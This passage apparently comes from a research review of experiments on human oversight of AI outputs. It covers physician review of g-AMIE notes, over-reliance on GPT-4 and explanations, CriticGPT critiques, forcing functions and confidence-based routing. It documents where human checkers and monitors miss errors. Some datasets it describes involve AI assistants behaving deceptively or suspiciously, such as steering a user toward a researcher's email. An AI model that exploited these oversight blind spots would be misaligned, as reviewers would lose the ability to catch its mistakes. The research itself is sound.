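Planted errors test whether checkers notice specific faults, but they don't show whether review improves the whole text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) measured that improvement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The system interviews a patient by text but must not give any diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient for a physician to review. Actors played the patients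 in 60 scenarios, each run once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions and wrote the same kinds of documents.

The reviewing physician sees everything on one screen, which the researchers call the clinician cockpit. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript of the interview is on the left, the note is in the middle, and the proposed message is on the right. The note has separate sections for what the patient reported, what anyone measured or observed, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. The physician can edit the whole note and the message, but not the transcript, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

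The 20 reviewing physicians all had experience supervising others. They did not know whether an AI or a clinician had prepared a case, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. The blinding kept them from judging a case differently because an AI had written it, though some may have guessed, since g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians'. It also makes the test less like a clinic, where the physician would know. Another 19 physicians then rated the notes before and after editing.

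| Who prepared the case | Message approved, with or without edits | Edits improved the diagnosis | Reviewed case rated good overall | Leading diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 93.3% | 6.7% | 68.3% | 81.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 93.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 80% | 20% | 35.0% | 53.3% |

For g-AMIE's cases, the reviewers' edits improved 4 of 60 diagnoses (6.7%) and made 13 worse (21.7%). The reviewed AI cases still scored highest because the drafts were better to begin with. Editing helped these drafts least, as expected from the break-even condition.

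Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across the quality measures after physicians edited the notes, but this doesn't show that physicians' edits are generally harmful. The reviewers and the raters may have wanted different things. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind the diagnosis, and a rater who valued that reasoning could mark the note down. When the researchers looked through the edits, they also found that physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE or the clinicians had made up or misremembered, a benefit the diagnostic ratings hardly capture.

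Vedadi and colleagues write that the study probably underestimates the clinicians it compared with g-AMIE, who had no training in text interviews where they had to withhold their diagnosis. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so this was not a randomized comparison. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, and the reviewers found the work demanding.

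### Looking it up can strengthen a wrong belief

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who, unlike physicians reviewing a medical note, mostly lacked the training to judge the answer themselves and had to research it. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw the answer from GPT-4 (June 2023 version), adjusted their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

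GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right on 74%, or 73% if they also had GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. They spent 20 minutes on each question and would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

The research helped somewhat, because participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But their confidence in wrong answers also rose after they saw them, and again after the research. Judging by their comments, this may be because many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and counted that in its favor. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

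Failing to find a contradiction is evidence for an answer if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. But a layperson who reads about the hearsay rule for 20 minutes would probably miss the contradiction. A wrong legal answer can also cite real rules and define its terms correctly, and each correct detail makes the conclusion look better supported than it is.

These results are hard to reconcile with an influential earlier experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model while answering difficult questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants did not have time to read in full. Participants who used the model did substantially better than the model alone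 and better than people without it. This looked like evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

In the transcripts for the MMLU questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while people whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants simply answered when they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

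That rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions, and the model gets 60% right whatever the subject. Following the rule, the person gets those 30 right plus 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72. The model alone scores 60, and the person alone, guessing at the rest, scores about 48. If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the rule adds only 1.5 points to the model's score, and the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the other 70 questions. Researchers can't tell from scores like these whether people will be able to supervise a better model.

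Part of the original finding still holds after the reanalysis. Hard questions tend to produce both long conversations and wrong answers, so the message counts don't prove that talking to the model was useless. In the QuALITY data, conversation length was not linked to accuracy. Participants there also had little chance of already knowing the answers, so the simple rule can't easily explain why they beat the model. On that task, questioning the model may have helped them.

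### The quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from two trivia tournaments. The 23 human players were experienced competitors, and their AI partners came from a pool of 16 systems using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the part of the game that resembles checking, a team of up to three people first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two AI partners' answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

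The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI partner was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever either AI had one would have given a score of 77.6%. The team or at least one AI started with the right answer on 81.2% of questions, which is the highest score possible from choosing among the starting answers. The final score was slightly higher because the teams sometimes worked out a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed.

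Over-reliance was rare. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Under-reliance was somewhat more common. When a team was wrong and could have taken a correct AI answer, it failed to do so 3.9% of the time.

That 1.7% isn't comparable to the two-thirds of faulty drafts that physicians missed, because it covers only questions that the team had already answered correctly. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in it. The players then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The team did accept wrong AI answers, mostly when it had no better answer of its own. These don't count as over-reliance, because the team would not have done better alone, but they would count as misses in a catch rate.

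The game also made checking easier in several ways. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, which gives each more chances to correct the other. Teams could also take disagreement between two AIs as a warning, which isn't possible with a single draft. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. Players also learned from round to round how good their partners were. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Checkers in the other experiments mostly had no such chance to learn.

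### Expertise, stakes, time and a first answer

Experts catch more errors than novices, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The physicians in the messaging experiment were also working in their own field.

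Being comfortable with technology does not make up for not knowing the subject. In the grading experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Knowing the particular answer seems to protect a checker. When quiz players revised an answer, they were right 92.4% of the time if they relied on their own knowledge of the subject, compared with 52.3% if they went by the AIs' confidence scores.

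Only one of these experiments varied the stakes directly. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The results below are from the experiment in which they reminded people of these terms before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
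| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. The incentive was only ten cents, and physicians might be more careful when their license or a patient's life is at risk. None of these experiments can show whether they are. The physicians reviewing g-AMIE's cases were only told to act as though they were responsible.

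There is less evidence on whether more time helps. The freelancers did not beat GPT-4 with twenty minutes of research per question, but they all had about the same time, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with an hour. More time might make matters worse for someone who starts with a wrong answer and keeps finding details that fit it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, calls for experiments on this question.

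People often recommend forming an answer before seeing the AI's, and the quiz results seem to support this. But the freelancers also gave their own estimate first, and they ended up no better than GPT-4. Writing down a guess gives a checker little reason to doubt a fluent explanation, and the freelancers' first answers were probably closer to guesses than the quiz teams' were. Quiz teams named the right answer 42.8% of the time without any options to choose from, while the freelancers' first estimates were, on average, only slightly better than even odds between two options.

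Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also do harm. When a quiz team was wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams took one AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the other disagreed. Neither Gor and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues had a group that saw the AI's answer without first committing to its own, so how much the order matters remains an open question in both settings.

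## Controlled experiments: what helps a checker find errors

Designers have tried to help checkers catch more errors by giving them assistance or by adding a step that makes them think before approving a draft. Both can also change how often checkers reject correct drafts. Average accuracy hides this, because assistance may lead checkers to accept more correct drafts but catch fewer wrong ones, and the two effects can cancel out.

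### Sources or explanations

A checker who sees the passage behind a claim still has to decide whether it supports the claim, whereas a model's explanation already includes that judgment. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of help with giving checkers only the whole document. The 162 participants, recruited online, judged 15 answers to questions about three popular-science articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The answers came from GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model. Its original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw.

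One group had the article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last had an explanation written by the same model.

| Checker saw | Seconds per correct verdict | Answers accepted | Verdicts right | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
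| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are not in the paper, but they follow from its averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the drop in errors caught with explanations is much too large to be. Explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had written the answers to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although all three groups trusted their supporting material about equally.

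The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify whatever answer it received. Sometimes it still explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A model prompted to look for errors might have helped more.

However, people who saw the passages rejected about one correct answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest this may have happened when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm an answer. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, the explanation group would be right more often than the passage group once the model was more than about 74% accurate, mostly because the explanation group accepts nearly everything. With a 95% accurate model, about 95% of that group's verdicts would be right, the same as if they had approved every answer without reading it.

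In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found this pattern with GPT-3.5. They divided 80 people into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. The model's explanations, which drew on Wikipedia passages, reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

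| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Both groups were right less often than someone who accepted every explanation would have been. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance.

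Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not clearly help them catch wrong explanations. They were right on only 43% of the claims with a wrong explanation, compared with 35% when people saw the explanation alone, and the difference could be chance. They probably did read the passages, since they spent as long on each claim as people who had only passages.

Arguments for both sides worked better when the explanation was wrong and worse when it was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The model argued for the claim by repeating that he ranks third, and against it by saying he ranks fifth, which is correct. A reader with no other source has to guess which argument is correct, and many participants chose the side that sounded more convincing.

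When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same facts in its explanation. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer warnings. The advantage of showing people evidence instead of a verdict has held up better. Jain and colleagues also found less over-reliance when raters saw only the search results and quotations.

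### When an explanation makes checking cheap

When checking an AI's explanation takes as much work as doing the task, skipping the check can be a sensible choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and that explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than solving the problem alone. The researchers tested this theory in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. They counted any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, whether or not the person would have done better unaided.

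On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in earlier experiments. On harder mazes, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes.

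Mazes are an unusually favorable case because anyone can check a proposed route by following it to see whether it runs into a wall. After reading a written argument that Joe Torre ranks third, a reader still has to find the ranking to check it. Prose explanations of this kind make an answer easier to accept but not much easier to check. A link to the exact line in a document does make checking easier, and should help most when the line is hard to find.

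### Seven requirements in a debt case

Court files are a good place to test that prediction. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases brought in Los Angeles by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Defendants there respond to only 6% of debt collection suits, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. They have about four minutes per file, and files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused judgment in 4% and reduced the amount in 10%.

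They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each case against seven requirements. The amount requested must match the complaint, and the file must contain a sworn declaration and proof that the defendant agreed to the debt. The other four concern the balance, the date of the last payment, the debtor's address, and the chain of companies that have owned the debt. For each requirement, the model first copies out relevant quotations and tables, and the software discards any it can't find in the filings. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the pages it relied on. The software's check prevents invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one or overlook the one that matters.

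After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers gave the assistant to some of them, chosen at random. Averaged over the seven requirements, assisted students were right about 94% of the time and unassisted students about 88%. Assisted students also took 26% less time. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Assisted students did better than the assistant alone on six requirements and worse on one, but their overall advantage could be due to chance.

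The students using the assistant correctly judged most of the requirements it got wrong. In a few cases they relied on it too much, accepting wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. When the assistant was right, they mostly agreed with it, including on many requirements that unassisted students got wrong, and these gains outweighed the losses from overreliance.

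Overall accuracy is less informative here than the number of defects found, because defects were rare. Each group made 1,428 judgments about single requirements, and only 89 of those requirements were defective, so a student who approved everything unread would have been right about 94% of the time. According to the published rates, unassisted students found 67 of the 89 defects and assisted students found 75. Six of the eight extra defects they found were mismatches between the complaint and the amount requested. Mistaken objections fell more clearly, from roughly 11% of sound requirements to 6%, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

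The checklist can't explain the difference between the groups, because the unassisted students worked through the same requirements and sub-questions. It may help explain why the unassisted students were stricter than the court, though they also had more than twice as much time per case as court staff. They rejected 73% of the cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had refused none of the 92 requests in one part of the audit, although six had defects that serious.

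Worledge and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant would have helped as much without the checklist or the citations, because no group used the AI without the checklist and none saw recommendations without citations. Both may have made checking easier, since a recommendation about a single date, with a link to the page, takes seconds to check, while a verdict on a whole 55-page file would take longer.

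The results for the different requirements do fit the explanation based on the effort of checking. Errors fell by 47% to 62% for the last payment date, the balance and the debtor's address, which all require searching many pages for a fact. The improvement could be due to chance for the chain of ownership, where the reviewer has to work out who sold the debt to whom.

### Critiques written by a model

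Unlike an explanation, which usually supports the answer, a critique points out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Training rewarded the model for the kinds of critiques the contractors preferred. Because the contractors knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found something important or only sounded thorough.

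For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own reviews, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. Their reviews were more complete than reviews people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than purely human ones. These contractors were in effect checking a second AI draft, since they often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones.

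All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critique leads someone to reject correct code. The researchers ran a test closer to that question on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

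This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people notice errors. CriticGPT chose which answers got a second look, so those answers may have included more bad ones to begin with. The researchers also did not independently verify that the lower ratings were deserved, and a convincing description of an imaginary fault could have lowered a rating too. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not think the reported problem seriously damaged the answer.

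CriticGPT's designers could adjust how much it complained. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

critique score = predicted human rating + k × number of passages criticized

A larger k produces longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Raising k is therefore likely to raise both the catch rate and the harmful edit rate in the accuracy formula. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data. The break-even condition implies that k should be lower when the code comes from a more accurate model.

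Today's models are far better reviewers than CriticGPT, but how thoroughly they check still depends on their instructions. In the test by Lijo described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed errors mainly when it was told in the prompt that they were rare.

### Making the checker think first

Another approach interrupts the checker without adding information, for example by asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Unlike the quiz and freelancer experiments, the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) also included people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

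The 199 participants were shown photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. The study tested three kinds of forcing. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

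When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people shown its suggestion from the start chose the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as when people saw the suggestion from the start (56%), while people without AI scored 42%. These averages imply that the forcing groups did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. If that loss is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a much better AI.

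The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign here that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. People also tended to give lower trust and preference ratings to designs with which they did better on the AI's mistakes, which could make them reluctant to use effective designs. When the AI was wrong, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy on the full task, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the others could be chance.

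Ghosh and colleagues tested questions that force people to think about the plan an AI writing tool shows before it writes. GPT-4o wrote the five plans and the drafts based on them, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some of the 214 participants had to name an assumption behind a step, others had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third group did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

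The paper's results only weakly support its abstract, which recommends the question about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. People who answered the assumptions question accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half those of the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it accepted more faulty plans than any other group.

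Timing may be part of the problem. These participants saw the questions only after they had read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were, whereas the people in the meal experiment who had to choose first did so before seeing any suggestion.

### When the assistance is taken away

Assistance could make people more accurate while they have it but less able to find errors on their own, much as Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills while a machine does the work. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

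The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

That looks like a loss of skill, but the study had no comparison group that did the same sessions without a chatbot. People may have grown bored with the task, or tired by the end of a 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The researchers had also removed the six items that the AI got wrong in testing, so participants had little reason to practice doubting it.

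In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry concludes from the study that people become reliant on an AI that "tells" them the answer, while one that "asks" questions helps them learn. The evidence for this is correlational. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the strategies used in each conversation. Guiding questions correlated with better detection of fake items at the start of sessions (0.46), while giving away the answer immediately correlated with worse detection (−0.31).

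But the study didn't assign participants to a chatbot that either asked questions or made statements. The chatbot adapted to what people wrote, so it may have asked more questions of those who were already reasoning well. The researchers also examined many strategies, and some would have correlated with accuracy by chance. Danry's advice may be right, but testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns participants to the two styles.

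Randomized experiments do support the more general worry that AI help makes people do less on their own afterward. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, who solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. About half had GPT-5 to help them. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

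| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone on problems they solved without AI, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 16 points to 6. In that experiment, the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could be due to chance.

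How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between chatbots that ask and chatbots that tell.

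These effects followed 10 to 15 minutes with an AI and were measured immediately after it was removed. Correct answers earned no extra money, and some people may simply have been annoyed at losing the help. Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone the next day, when the effect might have faded. Their participants also solved problems rather than checking drafts. Someone who checks drafts with AI assistance for months might lose more skill than they did, or might keep it through practice, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out.

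## Controlled experiments: sending only uncertain answers to people

Unlike assistance, which changes how a person judges a draft, routing changes which drafts the person sees. Four recent studies tested routing with language models and got quite different results, partly because a model's confidence predicts its mistakes much better on some tasks than on others.

### From 50 answers to a confidence score

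Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker's confidence by repeating each check and counting how often the verdicts agreed, rather than by asking the model how confident it was. The fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples written by people, checked each of the 1,918 sentences 50 times. Software discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the model's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. Since the verdict was always "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", the score ran from 50% to 100%.

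For example, if the model rates a sentence accurate in 30 of 33 outputs, the confidence is 91% and the model's verdict stands. If it does so in only 19, the confidence is 58% and the sentence goes to people. The researchers set the cutoff at 62%, which sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3%. Using the human verdicts added about 30 correct verdicts, which accounts for the whole rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

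People also did worse on these sentences than on the full set, where their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But the model's accuracy fell much further, and the gain from routing comes from that difference.

The researchers picked the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it will probably do slightly worse on new sentences. But the gain did not depend on that exact cutoff, because a range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the model alone.

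Routing also leaves many errors unchecked. The published figures imply that the model was wrong about 236 sentences, and that only 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. Even if the checkers had made no mistakes, the other 125 errors would have remained, and overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### Routing on other kinds of question

Rishub Jain, a lead author of the fact-checking study, also led two later projects that tried the idea on other tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 items from nine sources. Some were questions that tested specialist knowledge or were about long stories. For others, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The human answers came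 from 420 people recruited online, who could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on those tools.

The researchers dropped one source because the model got 98.3% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose cutoffs, then tested on the other 952. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four more correct answers. The researchers estimated that the study had roughly a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

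Sending answers to people could gain little, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The reverse was about three times as common. The confidence scores also failed to pick out the useful 8.9%. Researchers often measure how well such scores separate right from wrong answers with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and every confidence score that Xu and colleagues tried on the suspicious conversations came out at about 0.5. Recalibrating these scores can't help, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

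Yet people and the model detected different problems in those conversations. In one set, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address, while they missed technical threats that the model flagged, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Routing each kind of case to the better judge would have improved accuracy, but the confidence scores could not be used to tell the cases apart.

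Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with more room for improvement, so they excluded datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more. They ended up with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for instance, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three of the study's 416 raters answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Without assistance, the human answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

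People and Sonnet scored similarly but didn't get all the same items right. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tested real routers on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, adjustment method and pairing of people with a model. Some routers compared the model's confidence with the raters', and others used a cutoff or a statistical model. For each combination, the researchers took whichever router did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, the routers averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

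That is a demanding standard, because it assumes someone knows beforehand whether people or the model will do better on each dataset. The routers compare more favorably with always using the model. On the 3,163 test items, Sonnet alone was right 67.0% of the time. One simple router measured agreement among five Sonnet answers and among three raters, then used the answer from whichever group agreed more. It was right 67.9% of the time, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%, so the router achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

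The router failed mostly when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. In 39 cases, all five of Sonnet's answers about an unsafe robot instruction were wrong and the human answer was right. The router kept Sonnet's answer each time because human raters could at most match its unanimous agreement, and ties went to the model.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing by content. GPT-5.4-mini decided who should answer each question, using rules based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending social manipulation to people. This did no better than using the AI alone. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, the content routers and the agreement router all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% of such corrections were missed by every router. Routing by confidence estimates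 taken from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, didn't consistently beat the better single source.

### Helping people with the answers they receive

People receive the hardest items and would seem to benefit from help, but the model that would provide it is unreliable on those same items.

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. One group saw only the model's search results, and another also saw the quotations the model had selected. Six saw combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the ten groups.

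| Shown to the rater | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not report the 45% figure, but it follows from the others. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict were most accurate when the model was right but far less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy improved little. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of assistance that clearly raised accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a model can find a relevant passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

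Search results alone (68.7%) and opposing arguments (64.9%) made no clear difference, and raters may have ignored them. The opposing arguments took up twice as much space as the next longest form of assistance. Every form of assistance slowed raters down. Offering raters double pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce their over-reliance on the model's verdicts.

The researchers then repeated the version with quotations on 264 people to collect enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates the effect of the quotations. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part, so many of these raters had already practised the task. The 89.3% figure came from the first round, before raters had that practice.

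A final round made the comparison fairer. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Sending the uncertain sentences to raters gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so almost all the benefit of the quotations had disappeared. Showing raters the model's full output with its confidence now lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organization that tests assistance on new checkers may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping them.

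Xu and colleagues tested assistance that reveals the model's conclusions. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the model got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on items it got wrong, an increase that could be due to chance.

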